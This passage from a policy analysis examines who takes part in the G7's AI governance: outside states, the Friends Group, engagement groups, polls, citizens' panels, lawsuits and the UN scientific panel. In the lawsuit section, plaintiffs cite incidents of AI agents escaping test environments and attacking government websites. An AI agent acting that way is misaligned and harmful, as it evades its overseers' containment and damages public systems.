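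People can have a say in rules without voting on them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) expects democratic procedures to take different forms in global and domestic politics, and proposes examining outcomes as well as procedures. For a voluntary code, it might be enough to consult people while the text can still be changed. The G7 did little of this in 2023, and ordered its widest consultation after the eleven actions were final.

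The argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion. The United States can make American companies test their models without anyone's permission, and France can do the same with French companies. But the seven governments lack a good claim to set norms on behalf of everyone else. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a club as a group defined by what its members have in common apart from AI. The G7's members share wealth and democratic government, and neither is a measure of how much AI affects a country's people.

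### The case for small groups

Small groups can agree faster than large ones. Seven governments form 21 pairs that might have differences to settle, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. The G7 published a code about five months after deciding to discuss generative AI, and a worldwide negotiation would almost certainly have taken longer.

But speed also gives the first text more influence over later ones, so those left out of drafting it lose more. Speed is a good reason to start with a small group, with a fixed date for others to propose changes, but a poor reason to keep the group closed. The G7 has also not always been fast. Three years after the code, it still had no agreed test for whether a model is dangerous.

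Supporters can also point to the G7's expertise, though countries outside the group have expertise to offer too. G7 countries are home to most of the best-known frontier developers and several of the leading testing institutes, and a delegation that has never tested models may have little to add on how to run a test. But Singapore's AI Verify is one of the few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in Schwab and colleagues' sample.

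Outsiders also know things that testing experts do not. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports criticism that EU-style rules can clash with poorer countries' social norms, economies and capacity to enforce them. Similarly, Basel's experts knew their own large banks better than Tanzania's small ones.

Another defence is that G7 leaders answer to voters. Many governments in a universal forum do not, so it is fair to doubt that a rule with 193 signatures has as much democratic backing as the number suggests. However, voters in Ohio or Bavaria have little reason to punish a leader for a rule that works badly in Peru. The G7's parliaments also did not vote on the Hiroshima code, so even at home voters had only indirect control over it.

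The last argument is that good results can justify a rule, whoever wrote it. A test that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects people in Lagos as well as in London, and few of them would want to wait for a perfect procedure. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives a practical reason for wider participation. A regime may have to be global to work, because people who want to misuse AI can move or hide their location.

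Results are a much weaker justification when interests conflict. Rich and poor countries both gain from preventing a pandemic, but they may disagree about who gets early access to a model, how much a safety check should cost or which languages developers must test. On those questions, the drafters' own interests can lead them to sincerely believe a rule is good, as may have happened with Basel's regulators. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) calls for countries to be represented in the decisions themselves, and its case is strongest on these questions.

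## States without a seat

Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 186 are outside the G7. The European Union represents 24 of those at the G7, which leaves 162 countries with no say in its decisions, even indirectly. Some of the 162 are regular guests of the G7 or help write AI rules elsewhere, while others have almost no part in either.

### The count of 118

*Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, contains the best-known measure of exclusion. The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group the UN had set up the year before, recorded which countries were parties to each of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were parties to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none.

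The seven initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles on AI, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and by the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, and a 2023 statement by G7 ministers. Only G7 members could be parties to the G7 statement, so no other country could have been in all seven. But leaving out that statement would not change the figure of 118.

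The figure is still rough, because a country that helped negotiate a convention counts the same as one that signed a summit declaration written mainly by the hosts. It also leaves out the UN's own texts, which involved many more countries. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records 123 co-sponsors for the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024 and 145 for a July resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. If 118 of the UN's members were in none of the seven initiatives, only 75 were in at least one, so at least 70 of the July co-sponsors must have come from the 118. Co-sponsoring a resolution that passes by consensus requires little of a government, but it suggests that indifference was not the main reason these countries were missing from the seven initiatives.

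The count of 118 countries in none of the initiatives is now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated it. In February 2025, 58 countries agreed on a declaration at a summit in Paris, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. In July 2026, 29 countries, 10 of them African and 12 Asian, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China promotes (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). A new count that included these initiatives would almost certainly be lower, but it would not measure how much influence the newcomers had.

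### Where the Friends come from

The G7's main offer to outsiders is the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan started in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Akinai reports that by August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the European Union. Those countries make up 36% of the UN's membership.

The members come disproportionately from Europe. The table compares the UN's membership with the 57 countries named in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The table counts Cyprus as European.

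| Region | UN members | Friends, October 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and the United States | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Europe | 44 | 31 | 70% |
| Asia and the Middle East | 46 | 14 | 30% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| Oceania | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Total | 193 | 57 | 30% |

The three African members were Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria. The two in Oceania were Australia and New Zealand, so no Pacific island state belonged. The World Bank classed 42 of the 57 members as high-income, compared with about a third of the UN's members. None of the world's roughly 25 low-income countries had joined.

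The total also makes the group seem to extend further beyond the G7 than it does. The 57 countries included all seven G7 members and the other 24 EU states, so only 26 were not already represented at the G7.

Twelve more countries had joined by August 2026. They include Peru and Switzerland, which sent ministers to the Friends' meeting in March. Even if the other ten were all African, only 13 of Africa's 54 countries would be in the group, less than a quarter.

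### What a Friend can and cannot do

A country becomes a Friend by declaring support for the spirit of the Hiroshima process. The group meets regularly online and about once a year in person to exchange information, according to *Promoting International ICT Strategy* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Friends have no vote on the code of conduct or the reporting framework. The G7 had finished the code before the Friends group began in May 2024, but the framework's questionnaire was not yet final. In December 2024, the G7 members agreed among themselves on the final questionnaire and on how the framework would run. Companies from some Friends may not be eligible to report under it.

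Japanese officials have been fairly open about the group's purpose. In *International Developments on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), the communications ministry described the first in-person meeting as a chance to train people from developing countries and improve their understanding of AI policy and the process. Akinai reports that in October 2026 the minister, Fujii, told G7 counterparts that Japan would use the group to share G7 values globally. The foreign ministry also links its AI diplomacy to "the global expansion of Japan's AI business". These are ordinary aims for a government, but they are more about spreading existing rules than letting newcomers change them.

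Some governments outside the G7 value the group anyway. Of its 66 members in March 2026, 34 attended the second in-person meeting in Tokyo, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine countries sent ministers, including Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, and the Malaysian and Cambodian ministers gave the keynote speeches. *Minister Chea Vandeth Leads the Ministry Delegation to the 2nd Meeting* (2026), from Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, describes the Cambodian speech as an account of the country's experience and its vision for AI.

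The OECD also announced the pilot of its revised questionnaire at this meeting, more than two months before the launch. Friends could therefore have commented while the questions could still change, but there is no public evidence that any of them did.

### The Partners' Community and the action plan

Companies, international organisations and others that support the process can join its Partners' Community, which had 52 members by October 2026. A year earlier it had 26, including 17 companies, all American or Japanese. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* shows that Infosys, an Indian company, had joined by the following spring. The community gives the Friends Group staff and training it would otherwise lack, but a poor country's closest contact with the process may then be a company that hopes to sell it software.

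At the March meeting, the Friends and these organisations adopted an action plan for the year, all of it voluntary (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Four governments (Egypt, Japan, Singapore and Thailand) lead or help lead projects, compared with 11 companies.

The development organisations' projects are probably the most useful for poor countries. The World Bank and Japan plan to run AI Academy courses for Friends on skills, infrastructure, small AI systems and local languages. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) plans to help more than 20 countries prepare AI strategies and to help 14 governments expand African infrastructure, partly through access to computing power. Japan's aid agency intends to expand an online course for the Global South.

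In its entry in the plan, UNDP also promises to raise $10 billion, which it says would lead to 40 million jobs and $1 trillion in growth by 2035. It gives no breakdown of who would pay. Some companies' entries mostly describe things they already do. Anthropic lists its website and regular publications, and Autodesk mentions the free software it gives students and teachers.

Two projects might bring ideas from Friends to the people who write the rules. Singapore will work with Japan to compare the Hiroshima code with the guide to AI governance used by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Thailand will host a workshop with the OECD to test a policy toolkit on officials from the region. However, the stated reason for gathering their views is "to align with HAIP and the OECD AI Principles". Southeast Asian officials could change how the toolkit applies those principles, but none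 of the projects provides for amending the code.

### The partner countries of 2026

Partner countries get closer to the G7 than most Friends, but only for a year at a time and only at the meetings the host invites them to. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the Evian summit. It invited the same countries to its digital ministers' meeting in May, except with Switzerland in place of Egypt, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

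| Country | Digital ministers, May | Leaders' growth statement, June | Ministers on frontier AI security, October | Friends Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Invited | Not named | Not included | Observer in March 2026 |
| Egypt | Not invited | Supported | Not included | Member |
| India | Invited | Not named | Not included | Member |
| Kenya | Invited | Supported | Not included | Member |
| South Korea | Invited | Supported | Not included | Member |

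At the end of the growth statement, the G7 leaders describe the text as "the outcome of the discussion between G7 members" and say it benefited from exchanges of views with partner countries. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement, although it gives most of its AI work to G7 bodies and does not guarantee the three countries a part in it.

No government appears to have explained publicly why Brazil and India are not named. The paragraph on AI is an unlikely reason, because it requires nothing of either country. Other parts of the statement could have been harder to accept. The leaders criticise "non-market policies and practices", oppose arbitrary export restrictions, call for reform of the World Trade Organization, and advise countries with large trade surpluses or deficits on how to correct them. Brazil and India might also have wanted to avoid a text that looked aimed at China,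 their partner in the BRICS group of emerging economies. But Egypt also belongs to BRICS, so membership alone cannot explain why Brazil and India are not named.

In October all five partners joined the digital ministers online for the discussion of child safety, where France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online. The partners may be able to help shape that platform from the start. They had no such chance on frontier AI security, which the members discussed with only the OECD present.

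India has made the clearest public request of the five. At the Evian lunch, Modi called for broad access to frontier models and common testing standards. He had also warned in Paris in February 2025 against leaving behind the Global South, including India's 1.4 billion people. In their Evian texts, the leaders did not promise any of this.

Brazil attended the Friends' meeting only as an observer and four months later became a founding member of WAICO. A country can join both groups. Serbia was already a Friend when it helped found WAICO.

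### Middle powers that can build or bargain

Middle powers such as India and South Korea have companies, engineers and markets that frontier developers want. For example, South Korean firms make most of the fast memory used in AI chips. These countries can get a hearing on one subject, but that does not give them a say on others.

States without a G7 seat often negotiate with individual members instead. Japan and India agreed on an AI cooperation initiative in August 2025, and their officials held a first strategic dialogue in Mumbai and Bengaluru in April 2026. Two governments can tailor such a deal to their own needs, and India has more influence in bilateral talks than as one of several guests at the G7. But a bilateral deal cannot change a text the G7 has already adopted.

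Canada's experience shows how little a G7 seat can guarantee a middle power. Canada takes part in every G7 decision, but the US export order of June 2026 applied to Canadians as it did to all other foreigners.

Canada's plan of the same month, to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies, could make them less dependent on rules made in Washington even if they have no say in writing those rules. Participants would face the same shortage of computing power and the same disputes over cost and control as the backers of a European frontier model. They would also have to agree on who could cut off another participant's access. Unless countries outside the G7 helped to settle these questions, they would end up depending on Ottawa or Paris instead of Washington.

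### Small rich states with expertise but no invitation

Singapore, Switzerland, Norway and the United Arab Emirates can afford to send specialists to any meeting that admits them, but the G7 does not regularly invite them. Switzerland took part in the digital ministers' meeting in May but was absent in October, when the presidency invited only the summit's five partner countries, and only for part of the agenda.

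These states have had more success where the work is technical or membership is open. Singapore, Kenya and South Korea were founding members of the international network of AI testing institutes. Under the Friends' action plan, Singapore will also lead a session on the risks of AI agents, using cases from real deployments. Norway, Finland and Bahrain were among the first six states to support the Paris Call.

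This would be the easiest gap in the G7's membership to fill. The presidency could invite three or four governments like those of Singapore and Switzerland to the sessions on testing, and would probably get useful advice from them. But their interests are often close to those of the G7, and inviting them would make the sessions look more international without including any poor countries.

### States short of computing power, staff and money

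In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body found that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. The body considered it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even the richest struggled to get, so it recommended a shared minimum for those with no other source. A government without such clusters can still use a frontier model over the internet, but its researchers have little chance to train a large model themselves and learn firsthand how developers make choices about safety.

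A shortage of staff may be the greater obstacle to taking part in rule-making. An official who wanted to follow the G7's work on AI security in 2026 would have had to track four working groups, the OECD's questionnaire and several standards bodies. A large ministry can assign each of these to a different person, but in a small one, the same person may have to follow them all while also being responsible for broadband, data protection and the government's own websites.

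In SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, an expert named Burbano warns that countries in the region often adopt AI faster than their institutions can learn to regulate it. This leaves women, indigenous communities, informal workers and children particularly exposed to biased systems and lost jobs. Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay, considers regional agreements fundamental because AI is a "geopolitical issue".

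Regional bodies can help governments share the cost of hiring experts. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and its development agency has published papers on regulation and the future of work, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A few well-prepared African Union specialists could follow a negotiation on behalf of more than 50 governments. They would still need to see drafts early enough to consult those governments, and a process as fast as the one that produced the Hiroshima code might not allow that.

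Some poor countries have joined organisations that they can help found. Ethiopia, which was not on the Friends' list of October 2025, signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026. Its government called this a sign of the country's "strong commitment" to international cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, has good reason to present the decision favourably. Even so, Ethiopia could join WAICO at the start, while the Friends Group could only ask it to support a code that was already finished.

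The United States has also been seeking signatures for a joint statement on AI-led growth, which accompanied Pax Silica's June expansion. The statement commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026). A government with few AI specialists now has several rival texts to assess, and may sign one for the sake of its relationship with the sponsor before working out how the text fits with the others.

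### Does a state without frontier developers need a seat?

A defender of the G7 could reply that most of these states have nothing to regulate. Laos, for example, has no frontier developer and no testing institute, so giving it a seat would slow the negotiation without improving the result.

The G7 does not require its own members to host a frontier AI developer. Schwab and colleagues count five members that host none, and Italy has none either. If hosting one were the condition for a seat, the United States would be the only current member to qualify, and China would also qualify. France and Japan have seats because they are G7 members, and they have shaped the rules without a frontier developer by drafting texts, running meetings and paying for the follow-up. Indonesia or Nigeria could do some of this too.

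The reply is also incomplete because states do more than regulate developers. They buy AI for schools and hospitals, deal with the fraud and cyber attacks it makes easier, and answer to citizens who use it in languages that developers may barely have tested. The UN AI Advisory Body accepted that not every society needs experts who can build models, but argued that every society needs people who understand what AI can and cannot do, whether the technology is "bought, borrowed or built". Officials with that knowledge could tell developers which failures matter most in their country.

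The reply is strongest for secret technical details, such as an unrepaired flaw in banking software, which perhaps not even all G7 governments should know about. But the need for secrecy does not justify using the same closed meeting to decide what counts as an AI incident, or how soon other countries should hear of one. A bank in Peru may run the same software, and if the G7 members warn only each other, Peru's regulator might not learn of the flaw until there is an attack.

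## Civil society, workers and the general public

People who live in G7 countries do not automatically get a say in what the G7 writes about AI. Officials negotiate the texts in private, and parliaments do not vote on them. The engagement groups are the only official route for unions, charities and youth organisations to seek changes to a text before it is final.

### Thirteen groups and a tight calendar

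The French Foreign Ministry promised to involve 13 engagement groups in the G7's work in 2026. They represent business, technology companies, labour, young people, women, LGBT people, cities, universities, scientists, think tanks, foundations, lawyers and non-governmental organisations (the Civil 7).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Labour 7 and other groups present their priorities to the French foreign minister |
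| 17–20 May | Youth 7 holds its summit in Paris |
| 28 May | Tech 7 publishes its declaration |
| 29 May | Digital ministers adopt theirs |
| 5 June | Civil 7 publishes a video marking the close of its summit |
| 9 June | Labour ministers meet, with Labour 7 and Business 7 present |
| 10 June | Macron receives all 13 groups |
| 15–17 June | Leaders meet at Evian |

Recommendations are most useful while officials are still drafting. The Youth 7 finished nine days before the digital ministers adopted their text, and the Tech 7 published one day before. Groups can talk to officials before they publish, so these dates are only a rough guide to who was heard in time. But a group that made its case on AI only in its summit communiqué would probably have been too late.

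### What the Civil 7 asked for

In their G7 (2026) declaration of 29 May, the digital ministers thanked the business, technology, youth, labour and think-tank groups, "among others". They did not name the other eight of the 13 groups, including the Civil 7.

The Civil 7 met under France's presidency. Its *Achieving Global Health Equity* (2026) names the coordinator for the year as Coordination SUD, which brings together French organisations working on international solidarity. Coordination SUD expected more than 100 representatives from over 20 countries at the Civil 7 summit.

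The group had poor access to officials. In *Interview with Corentin Martiniault* (2026), published by the French development organisation Focus 2030, its representative says that it had few meetings with the government, none with the French sherpa, and no access to technical discussions on subjects such as development and the economy. The host's sherpa manages the drafts, so an hour with that official in March could have been more useful to the group than a reception with the president in June.

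However, AI was not one of the group's priorities. Martiniault describes two main requests to Macron, one for a proper place for civil society and the causes it defends, including climate, gender equality and international law, and the other about debt, tax and development aid. The summit's advertised themes did not include AI either. A year earlier, Civil 7's *Communiqué 2025* (2025) had included a request for "ethical governance of artificial intelligence" in a longer point about digital trade, but the wording was general enough for any government to accept without changing its plans.

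The digital ministers may have left the Civil 7 out of their thanks because it had given them little useful input. That would excuse the omission, but it would also mean the ministers had little from the engagement group most likely to speak for patients, consumers and people whom an automated system has wrongly refused a benefit. These people have no engagement group of their own.

### What workers asked for

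The Labour 7 represents trade unions in the G7 countries and the European Union. In *Strengthening Social Dialogue in times of crises* (2025), it asked governments to promote workers' participation in the "design, implementation and ongoing oversight of algorithmic management", the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work. A warehouse worker might then be able to question a productivity target before the software enforces it. The unions also asked for retraining, lifelong learning and investment in social protection.

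Labour 7's main statement for the Evian summit, *Addressing global imbalances through social justice* (2026), mentions AI in only one sentence, as a cause of widening inequality, and makes no specific request about AI.

The labour ministers met in Geneva on 9 June with union and employer leaders present. In their communiqué (G7, 2026), they agreed to set up an "AI Training Hub", an OECD-hosted online overview of training programmes. The stated aim of the training is to expand the use of AI in workplaces. The ministers added nothing new about workers' say over how employers use AI and referred back to a 2024 action plan.

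The G7 labour ministers' AI plan was stronger. Ministers promised to promote collective bargaining "including on the development, deployment and monitoring of AI", according to *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises* by TUAC, the body that represents unions at the OECD. The union and employer groups, Labour 7 and Business 7, had also agreed on a joint statement that year, *Shaping the advancement of Artificial Intelligence through social dialogue*. TUAC's general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, thought the ministers had "clearly listened" to some of the unions' concerns but had avoided saying specifically what they would do.

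A joint text from unions and employers does not guarantee that ministers will adopt it, though it ought to be persuasive because a minister cannot reject it on the grounds that business objects. In June 2026 the two sides presented joint proposals on decent work and on extreme weather, and the ministers did not formally adopt either, according to TUAC's *Labour 7 calls on G7 leaders to back joint proposals* (2026).

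The unions could not be sure that the G7 labour ministers would meet. By December 2025 France had announced no labour programme for its presidency, and the ministers had adopted no formal declaration under Canada's. In *L7 demands G7 restore labour agenda* (2025), TUAC regretted that a year of engagement had produced so few concrete results. France eventually convened the ministers, but the Labour 7 has to make the same case to each new presidency.

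### Which requests reached the final texts

The Youth 7 made the most detailed AI requests of these groups. Y7's *Final Communiqué* (2026) calls for a permanent G7 council on emerging technologies, made up of independent national authorities and a standing group of youth representatives. The council would standardise how countries authorise AI systems, supervise them and respond to incidents, using the Hiroshima principles as a basis. The delegates also wanted public computing power for universities, charities and small firms, and clear liability for companies whose systems harm people's physical or mental health.

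The TECH7 (2026) declaration comes from technology industry associations in the G7 countries and the European Union. The table compares some of the three groups' requests with the closest result in a G7 text.

| Group | Request | Closest result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 7 | A role for workers in designing and overseeing algorithmic management | No new commitment |
| Labour 7 | Retraining and lifelong learning | The AI Training Hub |
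| Youth 7 | A permanent council with youth members | None, though in October ministers considered a high-level group to coordinate their own work |
| Youth 7 | Child safety standards as a condition of selling AI | The leaders called default safety settings important, without requiring them |
| Youth 7 | Mandatory labels and watermarks on AI-generated content | Experts will go on sharing detection methods |
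| Tech 7 | The Hiroshima process as the main framework for making AI rules compatible | Ministers praised its revised questionnaire as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" |
| Tech 7 | Support for open-source AI | A shared vision and vocabulary for AI openness |
| Tech 7 | Help for small firms to adopt AI | A tool with which they can assess their readiness |
| Tech 7 | Export controls that let technology circulate among allies | None |

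The G7 was willing to offer training, tools and encouragement, but it did not accept the requests that would have placed duties on companies or given outsiders a permanent role in decisions.

Tech 7 did best, but this is weak evidence of lobbying power because ministers had already started some of what it requested. In its declaration, Tech 7 welcomed the G7's 2025 plans for small firms and asked governments to carry them out. It had no visible success on export controls. Fifteen days after Tech 7 asked for technology to move more freely among allies, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its best models.

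### The Élysée reception and the Evian lunch

When Macron received the 13 engagement groups at the Élysée Palace, they discussed AI alongside development, supply chains, the rule of law and the place of young people in democracies, according to the Élysée's *Réception des groupes d'engagement du G7 au Palais de l'Elysée* (2026). A week later, the heads of a dozen AI companies spent nearly two hours discussing only AI with all seven G7 leaders.

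Both meetings came too late to change much in the leaders' texts. The groups could hope to persuade one president, who would then have had to persuade six colleagues. The executives could make their case to Trump, whose government controlled access to the models under discussion. The technology industry had both kinds of access, since Tech 7 and the Business 7 also attended the reception.

At the lunch, Altman said AI's future must be shaped by "people, democratic institutions and society as a whole", according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). The published guest lists do not include any unions or citizens' groups.

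Macron had a good reason to invite the companies, because only they know certain things about their unreleased models. But other people have knowledge the companies lack. A nurses' union, for example, could have told the leaders how hospital staff behave when a system gives bad advice, which a developer's laboratory tests would not show. The lunch already included makers of video and image generators, and adding one or two guests such as the union would have taken little time.

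### What people tell pollsters

Most people belong to none of these groups, and surveys are the easiest way to find out what they think. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center polled adults in 25 countries, including every G7 member as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

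Public concern about AI does not closely follow G7 membership. Half of adults in the United States and Italy, both G7 members, were more concerned than excited about AI. Outside the G7, the share was almost as high in Brazil but only 16% in South Korea.

Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. The medians were 55% for their own country, 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in people's own governments ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. These figures are awkward for supporters of a US-led coalition, because its members might have to defend American leadership to voters who do not trust it. Pew did its fieldwork in the first half of 2025, a year before the order against Anthropic, so opinion may have changed since.

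In a larger study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters wanted international laws. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Part of that gap may come from the survey method, because online panels in poorer countries tend to overrepresent urban and better-educated people.

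Regulation in general is easy to support. Neither survey asked people to choose between the G7, the United Nations and a coalition of democracies, or to say how long they would wait for a useful model to be tested. Governments can reasonably conclude from the surveys that people want rules, including international ones, but get little guidance on who should write them.

### What people say after discussing it

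A survey may record an opinion that someone formed in a few seconds. In a deliberative exercise, organisers choose a cross-section of the public, give them information and time to discuss it, and then ask for their conclusions.

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected people met over several weekends and wrote recommendations for political leaders. EU negotiators had already reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not influence the most important European decision on AI.

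In October 2023, Meta paid for a larger exercise and ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts, answering the same survey before and after. Participants broadly accepted chatbots behaving like humans and drawing on past conversations, as long as users knew about it. These answers are useful to a company designing a chatbot, but Meta had chosen the subject, and a panel that set its own agenda might have asked whether Meta should release its models' weights.

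The best-documented case of a company changing something in response to public input is small. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants did not debate the proposals face to face. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In March 2024 it announced that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the written principles it used to train its commercial Claude models.

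OpenAI did something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their views with its rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. This was closer to a survey than a deliberation. In both cases the company decided which suggestions to accept, as a G7 presidency does with an engagement group's proposals.

It is harder to find a government that changed an AI rule because of a citizens' panel, and the G7 has never included one in its process. In May the digital ministers thanked the OECD and the Open Source Initiative as "knowledge partners" but did not mention a citizens' panel. A panel drawn from all seven countries could have discussed, for example, how much risk to accept from a model that is good at hacking, which the G7 has yet to decide.

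### Going to court instead

People who cannot influence a G7 text can ask a court to restrain the companies directly. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. In the headline of *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Public Citizen stresses biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of the dangers the G7's digital ministers named in May.

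The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property, including computer systems. They cite incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked government websites, and the companies' own warnings. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

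To bring such a case, the plaintiffs must show that the practices harmed them. They say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible.

Winning a complete halt would be much harder. The most serious harms in the complaint have not happened yet, and a judge might hesitate to stop five companies' research based on predictions, even the companies' own. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside oversight, seems more realistic. Florida asked for such an order in September in its own suit against OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm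 to users. They want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

After Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. That is a far bigger change than any engagement group obtained in 2026. The lawsuit's contribution is uncertain because alarm about AI was growing everywhere that month.

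A lawsuit has an advantage over a recommendation to the G7 because the defendant has to respond, while a sherpa can ignore a communiqué. If the case survives the early stages, the plaintiffs can also demand internal documents. Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, by contrast, each company decides how much to reveal.

But the courts are no more representative than the G7. If a California judge stopped the development of new models, people in Kenya and Brazil would also lose access to them, though they had no part in the case.

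### Who speaks for the public?

Nobody elected the Civil 7, the Youth 7 or the plaintiffs in San Francisco to speak for the public. Union members can vote their leaders out, but most workers in every G7 country don't belong to a union. A group's demands can also differ from what most people want. In Pew's survey, people with mixed feelings outnumbered those who were mainly worried, so it would be wrong to assume the public supports a halt to AI development.

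Doubts about whether unions and civil society groups represent the public are a good reason not to give them a veto, but they can still be worth hearing. A union can report how monitoring software affects warehouse staff even if most of them are not members. The same doubts apply to the Business 7 and the executives at Evian, whom the public did not elect either. If governments want to know what the public as a whole would accept, a randomly selected panel is a better guide than any organised group.

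Consultation can also be for show. Before the 2019 summit in Biarritz, also under a French presidency, the Civil 7 and the women's group warned that the G7's openness to civil society could turn out to be a "sham", according to Equipop's *G7 in Biarritz*. The Civil 7 made similar complaints in 2026. Focus 2030's *French Presidency of the G7* explains that France introduced an official label that organisations could apply to use for their events. The label gives them publicity but no influence over a text.

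Groups that take part may lend legitimacy to decisions they did not affect. But if they left, they would lose a chance to influence the outcome, since ministers sometimes adopt what unions ask for, as they did in the 2024 labour plan. The presidency could make the process more honest with little effort by arranging for every group to meet the sherpa before the first draft, then publishing which recommendations the G7 accepted and why it rejected the rest. The G7 would still reject most of the groups' recommendations, but the groups would know whether anyone had considered them.

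Finally, people in G7 countries already have governments to represent them, and elections can matter a great deal for AI regulation. Swenson reports that the Democrats who won back control of Congress in November 2026 stressed the need to regulate AI. Congress can impose duties on developers that the G7 cannot, so an American who wants binding rules may achieve more by lobbying a senator than by joining the Civil 7.

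Voters choose a government for many reasons, though, and few are likely to have considered the G7's view of algorithmic management. Governments also take advice between elections. OpenAI's employees and shareholders have votes and elected representatives like everyone else, yet G7 leaders still wanted to hear from Altman in person.

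## Wider forums and what they offer

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the UN General Assembly's yearly debate brought up AI, up from five four years earlier, by the count of the Assembly's president in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Most of these governments have no seat at the G7, but they can take part in the UN's two new AI bodies, a series of AI summits, an organisation that China is setting up in Shanghai, and regional groups. None of these forums can force a frontier developer to do anything.

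### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a panel of experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a forum for governments and others called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and speak for themselves rather than their governments. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General then proposed a list, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two experts each from the United States and Germany, as well as experts from Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The co-chairs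 are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The appointment would probably have passed without a vote if the United States had not requested one in February 2026. Members approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour, according to Desmarais (2026).

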